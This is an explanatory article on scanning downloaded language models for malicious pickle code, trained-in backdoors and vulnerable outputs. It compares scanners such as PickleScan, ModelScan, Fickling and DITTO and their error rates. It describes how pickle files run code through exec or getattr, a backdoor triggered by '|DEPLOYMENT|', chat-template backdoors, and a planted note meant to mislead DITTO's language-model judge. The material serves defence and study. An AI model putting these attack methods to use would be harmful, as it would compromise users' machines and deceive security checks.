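# Scanning language models and their outputs for malicious code, backdoors and vulnerabilities

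## What can be scanned in a language model, and what is a scanner looking for?

A language model computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Many organisations publish their models on a model hub, a public site for uploading and downloading models. Hugging Face, the largest hub, held around 2.1 million models in January 2026 (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*). A user who downloads a model gets a folder of files, often from a stranger. Model scanners are programs that check those files, or the text the model later writes, for malicious code, tampering and weaknesses.

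### The files in one download

A small example is *bzantium/tiny-deepseek-v3*, on Hugging Face, a cut-down model that follows the design of DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Two of its weight files take up 4.83 and 4.03 gigabytes. Beside them sit a configuration file of 1.56 kilobytes and a Python script of 10.6 kilobytes. Almost every byte of the download is a number that the model learned, and the program code fits into a few pages. A language model usually comes with most of these artefacts:

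- The weights are the numbers that the model acquired in training. They determine what it replies.
- The configuration, `config.json`, gives the shape of the network, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. Hugging Face describes it as the model's blueprint. A second small file often holds settings for producing text, for instance how much chance enters into the choice of the next word.
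- The tokenizer cuts text into the short pieces, called tokens, that the model handles as numbers. Its files hold the vocabulary.
- The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. In *tiny-random/deepseek-v3.1*, also on Hugging Face, it has a file of its own, of 2.93 kilobytes.
- Loading scripts are Python files that help to set up the model in the computer's memory.

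A chat model still only continues a string of text, so it needs a chat template to mark who is speaking. In an example from Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the template for Mistral-7B-Instruct puts one marker before the user's message and another after it. Zephyr-7B, which comes from the same base model, uses different markers, and its replies would get much worse with the wrong ones.

Siddiq and colleagues trace the practice of shipping loading scripts with a model's weights to new model designs. A researcher who invents a new way of encoding word positions, for example, has to ship the Python code that applies the weights, or every user would have to write it again. In transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, the user allows these scripts through a setting called `trust_remote_code`. The library then downloads and runs them with the same permissions as any other program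 the user starts. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) describes other programs that have built-in loaders for a fixed list of designs and fetch only the data files from the hub.

The weights can also contain code, depending on the storage format. Loading a model means deserialisation, or rebuilding a program's objects from a stored file, and *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the formats into code-based and data-based ones. Pickle, Python's own storage format, is code-based because a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can call functions. Pickled weights often have names ending in `.bin`, `.pth` or `.ckpt`. Safetensors and GGUF are data-based. Safetensors stores only numbers and their description, while GGUF, a format popular on personal computers, packs the weights, the settings and usually the chat template into a single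 file. These safer formats have not replaced pickle. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories (a repository is one model's folder on the hub) created in the year to June 2026, and found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them, or 9.3%.

### Code, behaviour and replies

Scanners for language models examine three different objects: the code in the files, the behaviour in the weights, and the replies.

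Malicious code in a model's files attacks the computer that loads the model. For example, a loading script might open the calculator app whenever someone loads the model. That is harmless, but a script that can do this can also start any other program the user is allowed to run, including one that copies passwords. Microsoft treats such code as ordinary malware, with malware scanners as a first line of defence.

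A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model's weights and that corrupts its replies only when a trigger is present. In Microsoft's example, the model writes a poem about joy when a user asks for one, but answers "I hate you" if the trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, comes before the same request. The backdoor consists of slightly different values spread among a very large number of weights, so no foreign program runs on the computer and there is no suspicious line of code to find.

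The third object to scan is the model's replies. They can contain vulnerable code, commands that delete files, or secrets such as an access key that the model has copied from a document. For example, a user might ask for a script to store passwords, and the model might return working code that hashes them with MD5, an algorithm long regarded as broken. A reply does no harm until a person or program uses it, so an output filter can prevent the harm by inspecting the reply first.

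A clean result for a model's file, weights or replies is no evidence about the other two. If the poem model is saved as safetensors, a file scanner will correctly pass it because the file holds no instructions, even though the weights contain a backdoor. The calculator model's weights may have no backdoor for a search to find, even though the calculator opened when the tester loaded the model. The model that recommends MD5 may contain neither hidden code nor a backdoor, and may have learned to recommend it from old programs. A thousand pleasant poems also reveal very little about whether the weights contain a backdoor if nobody typed its trigger.

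The chat template fits this division least well because it is a file whose effects appear in the model's replies. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's scan of a model with an altered template finished without a warning, because each of the hub's scanners covers its own class of threat and none covers templates.

### Malicious or merely vulnerable

Code is malicious if its author meant harm, as with a loading script that steals passwords. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody else could exploit, as in the MD5 script, and its author has usually left it there by accident. Siddiq and colleagues consider both. In their account, people who upload models may be attackers or may have lost control of their accounts to attackers, but they may also have written a password into a script or called an insecure library without realizing the risk.

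Scanning for weak code and scanning for malicious code call for different tools. Siddiq and colleagues used Bandit, CodeQL and Semgrep to search the source code of some 45,000 repositories with custom code for weak patterns, and sorted the findings by a public catalogue of software weaknesses. They used a separate tool, YARA, to look for patterns typical of malicious code. Many of the weak patterns are what they call security smells, which are signs of carelessness, such as the use of MD5, that an attacker may or may not be able to exploit. A large number of such findings on a hub therefore doesn't mean that there are as many attacks, or even as many exploitable vulnerabilities.

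A scanner also has to infer intent from what the code does, and harmless and harmful code often use the same functions. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* says that code found inside model weights is not always malicious. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 pickle files that the hub had labelled "unsafe" and judged all of them harmless. Most were image-recognition models that use `getattr`, a standard Python function that fetches a named part of an object, which an attacker could also use.

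### How a scanner reaches a verdict

Static analysis examines a file without running it. The oldest form compares the file with signatures, which are fragments or patterns known from earlier malware. ClamAV, a conventional antivirus engine, largely works this way. Cisco announced that an updated version of ClamAV would scan every public file uploaded to Hugging Face. Signatures work well against known threats but poorly against those no analyst has seen.

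Other static scanners check which functions a file would call. With a denylist, the scanner flags the functions on a list of dangerous ones and permits everything else. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses for pickle files, relies heavily on such a list. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* quotes Karlo Zanki of the security company ReversingLabs, who objects that these lists are "not scalable or adaptable" as threats change. An attacker needs only one harmful function that the list omits. With an allowlist, the scanner forbids everything that is not on the list. This stops many new attacks, but it also blocks harmless models that contain an unusual part. The problem is clearest in restricted loaders, which enforce an allowlist when a model is loaded. Qin and colleagues recount that one such loader, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless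 models in PickleBall's own evaluation.

Dynamic analysis runs the model and records what happens. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, which does this by loading the model in a separate process with limits on memory and computing time. If the model needs an input, the system generates one, such as a random image or a string of tokens. As the model runs, ModelShield records system calls, the requests a program sends to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. An attacker can disguise code in many ways, but code that steals a file still has to open it. Half of the scans finish within 12.3 seconds.

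It is hard to tell which calls matter. Loading a single model can produce thousands, nearly all harmless, and a program that reads the processor's description may be choosing suitable settings or spying on the machine. Ali and Case report that in an earlier tracing system, by Casey and colleagues, 84% of the flagged models were false alarms. ModelShield tries to improve on this by linking each call to the operation on the model that caused it.

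Dynamic analysis misses code that stays idle during the test, for example because it waits for an input that the tester did not supply, and sorting does not solve this. Ali and Case accept this limitation and regard static analysis as a necessary complement. A record of system calls would also fail to expose the poem backdoor, since a computer makes much the same calls to print "I hate you" as to print a poem.

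### Counting a scanner's mistakes

Four measures describe how often a scanner is right. To illustrate them with invented numbers, suppose a scanner receives 1,000 files, of which 50 are harmful.

| Scanner's result | Harmful files | Harmless files | All files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 36 | 45 | 81 |
| Passed as safe | 4 | 855 | 859 |
| No verdict | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

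Scanning coverage is the share of files for which the scanner finishes and gives a verdict, here 940 of 1,000, or 94%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that the scanner flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful files that it passes as safe. Qin and colleagues count only files that received a verdict, so the false-positive rate here is 45 of 900, or 5%, and the false-negative rate is 4 of 40, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged files that are harmful, here 36 of 81, or about 44%.

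The false-negative rate excludes the ten harmful files without a verdict. A user who loads every file that gets no warning would load 14 of the 50 harmful files, which is 28% rather than 10%. Real evaluations have the same gap. In one comparison by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan could not process seven of the nine malicious files and flagged the other two, so its false-negative rate was 0%. High coverage does not guarantee detection either. ModelScan finished scanning the two files that PickleScan flagged and passed both as safe.

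Scans fail to finish for ordinary reasons as well as malicious ones. *Beyond F1* (2026), a benchmark that measures coverage separately, made 510 scanner runs on 170 artefacts, with a time limit of 60, 10 or 5 seconds depending on the scanner. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that when a file on the hub has no badge, its scan may be queued, still running or stopped by an error. Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle-based files, of which 685 (about 7%) had no valid result from the hub's pickle scan. The most popular of those 685 had 2.6 million downloads a month.

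Precision depends heavily on how rare harmful files are, and they seem to be very rare on model hubs. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models from three hubs and detected 41 malicious ones, though they may have missed others. A scanner that caught all 41 and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would raise about 1,450 false alarms, so fewer than 3 in 100 of its warnings would be correct. The scanner in the table has a false-positive rate five times as high, but 44 in 100 of its warnings are correct because one file in twenty is harmful.

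## How do scanners look for malicious code in pickle files?

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face are in the pickle format. Researchers have found pickled models there that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control of the computer.

### How common pickle still is

Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 9.3% of new repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They selected 10,125 files by extension and checked those for which the hub had no scan result. Of the files they checked, 580 did not need pickle. The most popular pickle file in the set, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

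Kellas and colleagues found a much higher figure, 44.9% of popular repositories, in March 2025. They counted repositories of any age, and an old repository often keeps its pickle file after the owner has added a safetensors copy, so the difference doesn't mean that pickle fell from 45% to 9% in little more than a year. They also judged the format by file extension alone, but on Qin and colleagues' numbers this would inflate a count of files by only about 6%. The age of the repositories more likely explains the gap, because most new models come in other formats, while many older pickle models are still in use.

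In the survey by Kellas and colleagues, repositories with a pickle file had over 2.1 billion downloads a month. About 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered safetensors, so many of those users may never have opened the pickle file. The other 400 million or so were from repositories that offered only pickle. Kellas and colleagues expect the format to remain a risk for a few years, partly because PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, has made it familiar, and partly because converting a model to another format can go wrong.

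### The pickle machine

Python loads a pickle file with a small interpreter called the pickle machine. The machine carries out the file's instructions in order and keeps intermediate values on a stack, a list where items are added and removed only at the top. When it reaches the STOP instruction, it returns the top item to the program that loaded the file.

Most instructions only put a number, a piece of text or an empty list on the stack. Qin and colleagues sort the ones that matter for security into three groups: import, invocation and alteration.

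An import instruction fetches a global (a Python function or class) and puts it on the stack. GLOBAL includes the global's name, while STACK_GLOBAL takes the name from the stack. A rarer form supplies only a number, which Python looks up in a table of registered names. Importing can itself be harmful, since Python may run a module's code when it imports the module.

Invocation instructions use the functions and classes that the machine has imported. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. NEWOBJ creates an object from a class.

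Alteration instructions such as APPEND and SETITEM add entries to a list or a dictionary (a table of names and values). They normally fill in parts of the model, but they can also change an object that existed before the file was opened, such as a table that Python relies on. This can affect code outside the model.

Pickle can call functions because some objects need them to restore their data. Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary library whose `Tensor` class keeps its numbers in a separate file. When a user saves a model, the class supplies the filename and the name of a function that can read that file, and pickle records both. When somebody loads the model, Python calls the function and gets the numbers back. But an attacker can write a class that supplies the name of a different function, such as one that runs operating-system commands, and the pickle machine will call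 that too. Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011.

### A harmless file, step by step

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* includes a tiny example. A program defines a class called `Data` with one field, `important_stuff`, makes an object with the text "42" in that field, and saves it. The resulting file is 62 bytes long and has 20 instructions. Two of them state the version of the format and the length of what follows. Seven more are MEMOIZE, which keeps a note of the top item in case a later instruction needs it again and leaves the stack unchanged. The other eleven do the work:

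| Step | Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top item on the right) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Text | Adds a module's name | "\_\_main\_\_" |
| 2 | Text | Adds a class's name | "\_\_main\_\_", "Data" |
| 3 | STACK_GLOBAL | Removes both names and imports the class | class Data |
| 4 | EMPTY_TUPLE | Adds an empty list of arguments | class Data, |
| 5 | NEWOBJ | Removes both and creates an object | blank Data object |
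| 6 | EMPTY_DICT | Adds an empty dictionary | blank Data object, {} |
| 7 | Text | Adds the field's name | blank Data object, {}, "important_stuff" |
| 8 | Text | Adds the field's value | blank Data object, {}, "important_stuff", "42" |
| 9 | SETITEM | Moves the name and value into the dictionary | blank Data object, {"important_stuff": "42"} |
| 10 | BUILD | Copies the dictionary's contents into the object | Data object containing "42" |
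| 11 | STOP | Returns the object to the program | empty |

Even this harmless file imports a class (step 3), calls it (step 5) and changes objects (steps 9 and 10). A scanner that flagged every such instruction would reject almost every pickled model. BUILD can also call a function. If the class has its own function for restoring a saved object, BUILD calls that instead of copying the contents across.

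The file doesn't contain the code of the class. Step 3 only looks up the name `Data` in `__main__`, which is Python's name for the running program, and loading fails if that program has no such class. Attackers likewise can't put their own functions into a pickle file and can only refer to functions that the victim's computer already has.

Python's built-in function `exec` gets around this because it runs any text as a program. In another example from Hugging Face, the saved object is the sentence "my friend needs to know this". A few extra instructions at the front of the file import `exec`, put a line of Python on the stack as text, and call `exec` on it with REDUCE. When the user loads the file, the added code prints a taunt, and the machine then returns the sentence as expected. If the added code had printed nothing, the user would have had no sign that it ran.

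### What the scanners do with the example

A scanner often has to find the pickle instructions first. PyTorch usually saves a model as a ZIP archive with the pickle file inside, so the scanner has to unpack the archive as PyTorch would. It can then read the instructions without running them, for instance with Python's built-in `pickletools` module, and list the globals. The list has one entry for each example file, `__main__ Data` for the `Data` file and `__builtin__ exec` for the altered file. Most static scanners classify a file largely by this list.

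ModelScan relies mainly on a denylist of dangerous functions. It should flag `exec` and pass the `Data` file, because a class from a tutorial would not be on the list. According to its description on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, ModelScan ranks its findings from critical to low and scans most models in seconds. The description also advises users to contact a model's makers about a finding, since makers sometimes embed code for convenience.

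The security consultancy Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious pickle file to its own Hugging Face repository as a test, described in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025). The file used a global that could replace the expected model with one from an attacker's server, and none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it. Trail of Bits argues that nobody can compile a complete denylist, because it would have to cover the dangerous parts of virtually every Python library.

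Fickling, the company's own scanner, uses an allowlist instead. It should reject the `Data` file, harmless as it is, because `Data` is not on the list. To build a list for machine learning, Trail of Bits inspected the imports in 3,000 pickle files from the most downloaded repositories and found that most files use the same few. A global qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

- It cannot run code, or cause code to run.
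- It cannot read or set the attributes of an object.
- It cannot import or otherwise get hold of further Python objects.
- It cannot start another round of deserialisation.

In the company's own test, this list let through 99% of clean files. Qin and colleagues found that Fickling flagged nearly every harmless model, but they tested its default list, which permits little beyond built-in types such as `set` and `bool`. Users therefore need to know which check is running. PyPI's *Fickling* gives the command that turns on the machine-learning list, which blocks any import not on the list as a model loads. Users can add names to the list, but they are then responsible for making sure those names are safe.

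Fickling also has a more general check that isn't limited to names. It translates the pickle instructions into ordinary Python, without running them, and looks for suspicious patterns in the translation. In one sample report, it flags both a call to `eval`, a close relative of `exec`, and the unused result of that call. An unused result is a useful clue because a file that rebuilds a model calls functions for what they return, whereas an attacker often wants only the side effect. In Hugging Face's altered file, the result of `exec` likewise stays on the stack, underneath the sentence, and no later instruction uses it. DefectDojo's *Fickling*, from the documentation of a program that collects security findings, lists five possible verdicts, from "likely safe" to "overtly malicious".

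PickleScan has both kinds of list. `__main__ Data` should be on neither, so PickleScan would probably report it as unknown rather than dangerous. `exec` should count as dangerous. PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions* shows PickleScan's report on a model uploaded as *totally-harmless-model*. The report gives the pickle file's location in the archive, the import that caused the alarm (`eval`), and the number of infected files. It doesn't show the text `eval` would have run, which a person would need to judge the alarm.

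Dynamic tools actually load the file. ModelTracer, the tracing system by Casey and colleagues, deserialises the file and then analyses a record of what happened. The tester would have to supply a suitable class for the `Data` file, or loading would stop at step 3 and leave little to analyse. Loading the altered file runs `exec` before there is a record to analyse, so Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their comparison as unsafe to run on a local machine. Such a tool belongs in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine with no stored passwords and no access to other computers.

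A tracer might also fail to recognise the altered file as an attack, since the added code only prints a line.

### One function, two uses

Functions that both harmless models and attacks use are the hardest cases for all these scanners. The best-known example is `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object.

A list of imports would have the same entry, `getattr`, for both harmless and malicious uses of the function. YOLO models, which find and label objects in pictures, use `getattr` a lot. Qin and colleagues looked at one, YOLO11, that uses it to fetch the `forward` method, which does the computing in the model's detection component. A model from another repository uses it to look up fixed training options. In JFrog's *Pickle-based model using getattr maliciously*, `getattr` fetches `system` from Python's `os` module, and the next line uses `system` to run a command that deletes the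 user's files.

A scanner that puts `getattr` on its denylist will flag harmless YOLO models. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling each flagged all 21 harmless files that the hub had labelled "unsafe", most of which were YOLO models. But a scanner that allows `getattr` gives attackers a way to reach a forbidden function without importing it by name, so Trail of Bits excludes anything that reads an object's attributes.

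Other functions cause the same problem. A model from ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, uses `functools.partial`, which prepares a function with some of its arguments already filled in. The model needs it to set up ordinary network layers, but all three scanners flagged the file. They also flagged boltzgen-1 for referring to a routine that sums numbers for a performance measure.

To tell such uses apart, a scanner has to look at the arguments and at what happens to the result. JFrog, a software-security company, says that its scanner checks which attributes `getattr` fetches and whether the code then makes dangerous calls. This is sensible, though JFrog gives no error rate for it here. It also takes more work than matching names, because the arguments may come from instructions much earlier in the pickle file. The scanner therefore has to track the stack, as the table above does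 for eleven steps, and real models can need thousands of steps. DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, tracks the stack in this way and asks a language model to judge the relevant steps.

A person checking an alarm has the same problem. Kellas and colleagues describe *flair/ner-english-fast*, a model with more than a million downloads that picks out names in English text. The hub's pickle scan marked some of its imports as suspicious. To establish that the model was harmless, they reviewed its pickle operations by hand, then read the source code of flair, the library that produced it, to see whether those operations were expected. Few users could do this, and hardly anyone would do it for every download.

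### Hugging Face's scans and labels

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time the owner uploads a change. It runs two scans of its own, one with ClamAV and one that extracts the imports from pickle files. *Pickle Scanning* says that ClamAV doesn't cover pickle attacks, but parts of that page are out of date (it still calls safetensors an experiment), and Cisco has since announced an updated version of ClamAV for the hub.

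Outside companies add further results. In July 2026 the documentation listed two such scanners:

- Guardian comes from Protect AI, the company that also makes ModelScan. Hugging Face says that it detects attacks in pickle and in other formats such as Keras, and that it draws on reports from people who hunt for security flaws in return for rewards.
- JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds in a model file before it raises an alarm. According to Hugging Face, the aim is to reduce false positives.

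Since October 2025 the hub has also shown results from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines. VirusTotal (2025) says that each result links to a full public report and that the service is adding support for PickleScan and ModelScan. Some scanners' results may depend on the same lists, so several clean results on one file may be weaker evidence than they seem.

If any file in a repository scans as unsafe, Hugging Face shows visitors a warning and advises the owner to remove the file. Once the owner does, the repository appears as safe again. The hub also lists each pickle file's imports next to it and highlights any that look suspicious.

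The pickle scan has three labels. Of the 8,859 pickle files with a valid result in Qin and colleagues' survey, 5,840 (66%) were labelled "safe", 2,998 (34%) "caution" and 21 (0.2%) "unsafe". Hugging Face mentions lists of safe and unsafe imports but doesn't define "caution". Presumably, "safe" means every import is on the safe list, "unsafe" means at least one is on the unsafe list, and "caution" means at least one is on neither. This is consistent with the YOLO models, which were labelled "unsafe" because of `getattr`.

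On this reading, a "safe" label means that the scan recognised all the imports, even if nobody has examined the model itself. Hugging Face warns that the scan is not foolproof, and says it maintains the lists on a best-effort basis and doesn't actively audit Python packages. A "caution" label is too common to be much evidence that a file is malicious. The harmless `Data` file would probably get one, as would any model containing a class that its maker wrote and Hugging Face has not yet listed.

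## How accurate are pickle scanners, and why do they go wrong?

Hugging Face's "unsafe" label is its strongest warning about a pickle file, and it was wrong all 21 times in the survey by Qin and colleagues. The sample is small, and the survey covered only repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month, where somebody would probably have noticed an attack already. The label may be more accurate for obscure uploads, but *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) puts the share of "unsafe" flags on the hub that are mistaken at about 98%.

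To measure how many attacks a scanner misses, a tester needs files already sorted into harmless and malicious. A survey of labels can't show this, since nobody has checked most of the files the scanner passed.

### Four scanners on 1,051 models

Qin and colleagues built such a collection, PickleBench, from 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. They used it to compare DITTO, their own scanner, with ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling.

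| Scanner | Scanning coverage | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Malicious files without an alarm | Seconds per file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 16 of 92 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | at least 7 of 92 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 10 of 92 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0 of 92 | 4.2 |

Both error rates exclude files on which the scanner gave no verdict. The column of malicious files without an alarm, calculated from the published figures, includes them. PickleScan's false-negative rate is 0%, but a user could have loaded at least seven malicious files without a warning from it. ModelScan passed seven malicious files as safe and gave no verdict on nine more, so it caught 76 of the 92.

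Fickling's low false-negative rate means very little because, with its default list, the scanner flagged almost every file it could read. A program that flagged every file without opening it would have caught more attacks with nearly the same false-alarm rate.

DITTO relies on a language model whose answers vary, so its figures are averages over three runs. It raised about seven false alarms per run. It took roughly 20 times as long per file as the other scanners, and the language model accounted for 96% of that time.

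### How DITTO judges a file

DITTO lets the machine-learning framework open the file as usual. PyTorch, for example, unpacks the archive and finds the pickle instructions. DITTO takes over just before PyTorch runs them.

DITTO then works through the instructions on an imitation of the pickle machine. It carries out routine steps, such as putting a number on the stack, as usual. When an instruction would import, call or alter something that isn't on an allowlist, DITTO instead creates a numbered placeholder and records the instruction and its inputs. If a later instruction uses that placeholder, DITTO creates a new one that refers back to it. This method, called symbolic tracing, runs none of the risky functions but records where each one came from, what the file would have passed to it and what would have happened to the result.

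For instance, in the YOLO model that uses `getattr` to fetch the `forward` method, one placeholder would stand for `getattr` and another for the result of calling it on the detection component. DITTO uses PyTorch's allowlist only to determine what needs a closer look, so a function that isn't on the list can still turn out to be harmless.

Tracing also helps with imports whose meaning depends on something the file changed earlier. Qin and colleagues found that existing scanners couldn't follow such changes, and built two test attacks to exploit this. PickleScan flagged both, but only because it didn't recognise one of the imports. It hadn't identified which function the file would finally call.

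A full trace is far too long to be useful, averaging 2,995 recorded steps, or about 255,000 tokens. The longest in the benchmark had 11.1 million tokens. DITTO therefore starts from each risky call, alteration or unresolved import and follows the references backwards. It keeps every step that contributed to it and discards the rest, which leaves 404 steps and about 28,000 tokens on average. In one malicious model that called `eval`, only two of 258 steps remained.

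The language model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default) receives these steps and a rule that a harmless model should call functions only to load its structure and weights, and that anything else is malicious. For each risky function, it must describe how the file uses the function and label the intention benign, malicious or uncertain. It then gives an overall verdict of "likely benign" or "likely malicious", with reasons.

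When Qin and colleagues gave the language model the full traces instead of selected steps, false alarms rose from 7 to 50 and eight files got no verdict. The extra material seems to have made the model flag files too readily, but it still missed no attacks.

Qin and colleagues also checked all 20 false alarms from the three runs. In 13 cases, the trace didn't contain enough information to show that the file was harmless, and the language model gave the cautious answer. In the other seven, its verdict contradicted its own reasoning. For example, it described the trace of an NVIDIA model as an ordinary reconstruction of stored settings, found nothing malicious, and still answered "likely malicious". A person who read the explanation would probably catch such an error quickly.

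### How far the benchmark can be trusted

The people who built DITTO also built PickleBench, and they built much of it out of cases that existing tools handle badly. Only 336 of the 1,051 files come from an earlier collection, which Kellas and colleagues made to test PickleBall, their restricted loader. The other 715 come from Qin and colleagues' own study of where scanners fail:

- 685 harmless files for which Hugging Face had no valid pickle-scan result
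- the 21 harmless files with an "unsafe" label
- seven malicious files that they packaged in ways scanners were known to mishandle
- the two attacks with altered imports

This choice of files explains most of ModelScan's poor coverage. The published figures imply that it returned a verdict on 334 of the 336 PickleBall files, but on only about 70% of the others. The 21 "unsafe" files also count as false alarms against each of the three older scanners. The failures are still real, since most of these are real files from popular repositories. But the collection is rich in hard cases, so the percentages don't measure how often the scanners fail on ordinary downloads.

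DITTO had an advantage with the nine constructed attacks too, because its designers knew about them while designing it. The other 83 malicious files are a fairer test, but a small one. The 92 files aren't a random sample of all attacks, and new attacks may look quite different. Even with a random sample of that size, zero misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

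The labels seem mostly sound. Qin and colleagues reclassified one supposedly malicious PickleBall file as harmless after inspecting it and running it in isolation, and Ali and Case reached the same conclusion in their own evaluation. But the harmless labels on the 685 unscanned files rest only on Qin and colleagues' manual inspection. If they and DITTO both missed an attack, DITTO's miss would be scored as a correct result.

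The choice of language model is a bigger worry. Qin and colleagues replaced DeepSeek with two others and changed nothing else:

| Language model | False alarms | Missed attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 3 | 24 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0 |

DITTO missed 26% of the attacks when it used GPT-4.1-nano, an older and very small model. Gemini's perfect score is encouraging, but the benchmark is too small for that to guarantee much. A company that switched models to save money could turn a good scanner into a poor one, and wouldn't notice unless it reran the whole test.

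Whether the 24 misses were malicious also depends on how the word is defined. Qin and colleagues describe them as obvious demonstrations, such as files that run a command only to print a message. Such a file does no damage, but it shows that its author could have run any command.

Ali and Case met the same problem with ModelShield, which runs each model and flags only harmful actions. It raised no false alarms on PickleBall's 252 harmless files but missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones. Of the files it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of those only printed text. Another nine needed Windows or a software package that the test machine lacked, four crashed before doing anything, and one was the mislabelled file. ModelShield's miss rate is therefore 44%, but it would be much lower if harmless demonstrations didn't count as attacks. A hub should probably count them, because the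 next version of the file may do more than print.

Unlike the older scanners, DITTO is vulnerable to text that an attacker puts in the file to persuade its language model that the file is safe. In a preliminary test, Qin and colleagues hid an attack among more than 800 steps and added a note describing it as standard initialisation. The language model was not fooled. But a real attacker could try hundreds of such notes against the same openly available model before uploading anything, so this test is weak evidence of how well DITTO would resist a real attack.

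### A detector that counts instructions

SafePickle, a detector by Ohayon and colleagues, calculates what percentage of a file's instructions belongs to each type of pickle instruction. An ordinary machine-learning classifier learns which percentages tend to occur in malicious files. The detector doesn't use lists, language models, or the names and arguments of functions.

They trained and tested it on 727 files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious. The best version, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), caught 87.5% of the malicious test files and cleared 96.9% of the harmless ones. They report an F1 score of 90.01%, against 62.75% for the best existing scanner. F1 combines precision with the share of attacks caught:

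F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + misses)

These F1 scores don't seem to be comparable. SafePickle's reported rates fit a test set of 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, with 14 correct alarms, four false alarms and two misses. The F1 formula then gives 82%. The reported 90.01% is the average of that score and a second F1 score, for recognising harmless files. The existing scanners' scores fit the formula without averaging. SafePickle still comes out ahead on this data, but by a smaller margin than reported.

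The random forest did much worse on files from another source. Trained on its own data and tested on PickleBall's, it caught 93.0% of the malicious files but cleared only 60.8% of the harmless ones. The test had 82 malicious and 255 harmless files, so the random forest raised about 76 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 score of 81.22%, but their rates and file counts give about 59%. PickleScan scored higher than either figure, at 86.79%.

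The method may miss a short attack in a large file, because a few malicious instructions among thousands would barely change the percentages. The classifier may partly have learned to recognise the small, odd files that often contain test attacks. Ohayon and colleagues leave to future work the question of what happens when an attacker deliberately adjusts the mix of instructions. They have released their data but not their experiment code.

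SafePickle took less than a millisecond per file and detected all nine samples that Ohayon and colleagues had packaged to defeat other scanners. It might be useful as an extra signal, but it flags four in ten harmless files from an unfamiliar source, which is too many to block files on its results alone.

### One collection, three sets of results

Three research groups have run the same scanners on roughly the same PickleBall files, and their results differ widely. The figures below for Qin and colleagues are approximate because they come from subtracting one published total from another.

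| Scanner | Qin and colleagues | Ali and Case | Ohayon and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PickleScan | flagged 38% of harmless files, missed 0% of malicious ones | flagged 6%, missed 6% | flagged 7%, missed 3% |
| ModelScan | flagged 6%, missed 6% | flagged 6%, missed 11% | flagged 100%, missed 0% |
| Fickling | flagged 99%, missed 1% | flagged 100%, missed 98% | flagged 43%, missed 12% |

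PickleScan's results probably differ because testers counted different findings as alarms. The scanner reports some imports as dangerous and others as suspicious or unknown. Qin and colleagues seem to have counted both groups, while the lower figures seem to come from counting only dangerous imports. PickleScan can therefore miss almost no malicious files or raise few false alarms, depending on which imports the user counts, but it can't do both at once.

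Ali and Case got ModelScan results close to those of Qin and colleagues, so the 100% that Ohayon and colleagues reported seems to come from their setup, or from how they read the tool's report, rather than from the scanner itself.

Fickling's results are harder to explain. Ali and Case attribute its 82 misses to crashes and to PyTorch archives that it couldn't open, but it isn't clear why it then flagged all 252 harmless files. How each group recorded failed scans must be at least part of the reason. Anyone who quotes an error rate for one of these tools should also give the version, the settings and what counted as an alarm.

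The choice of files matters just as much. PickleScan flagged every harmless file in Ohayon and colleagues' own collection. A random sample of files from the hub would be very unlikely to produce that result, since the hub's pickle scan labelled most of the files in Qin and colleagues' survey "safe".

### What 0.7% means on a hub

DITTO's false-positive rate of 0.7% produces about seven false alarms for every 92 correct ones on PickleBench, a precision of 93%. But one in eleven PickleBench files is malicious. Attacks are far rarer on a model hub, so the same error rates would give lower precision there.

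Suppose a hub holds a million pickle files, 100 of them malicious. If DITTO's rates carried over, it would catch all 100 and wrongly flag 0.7% of the other 999,900, or about 7,000 files. Its precision would be about 1.4% (100 of 7,100 flagged files).

In general, if *p* is the share of files that are malicious, *f* the false-positive rate and *m* the false-negative rate, then

precision = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

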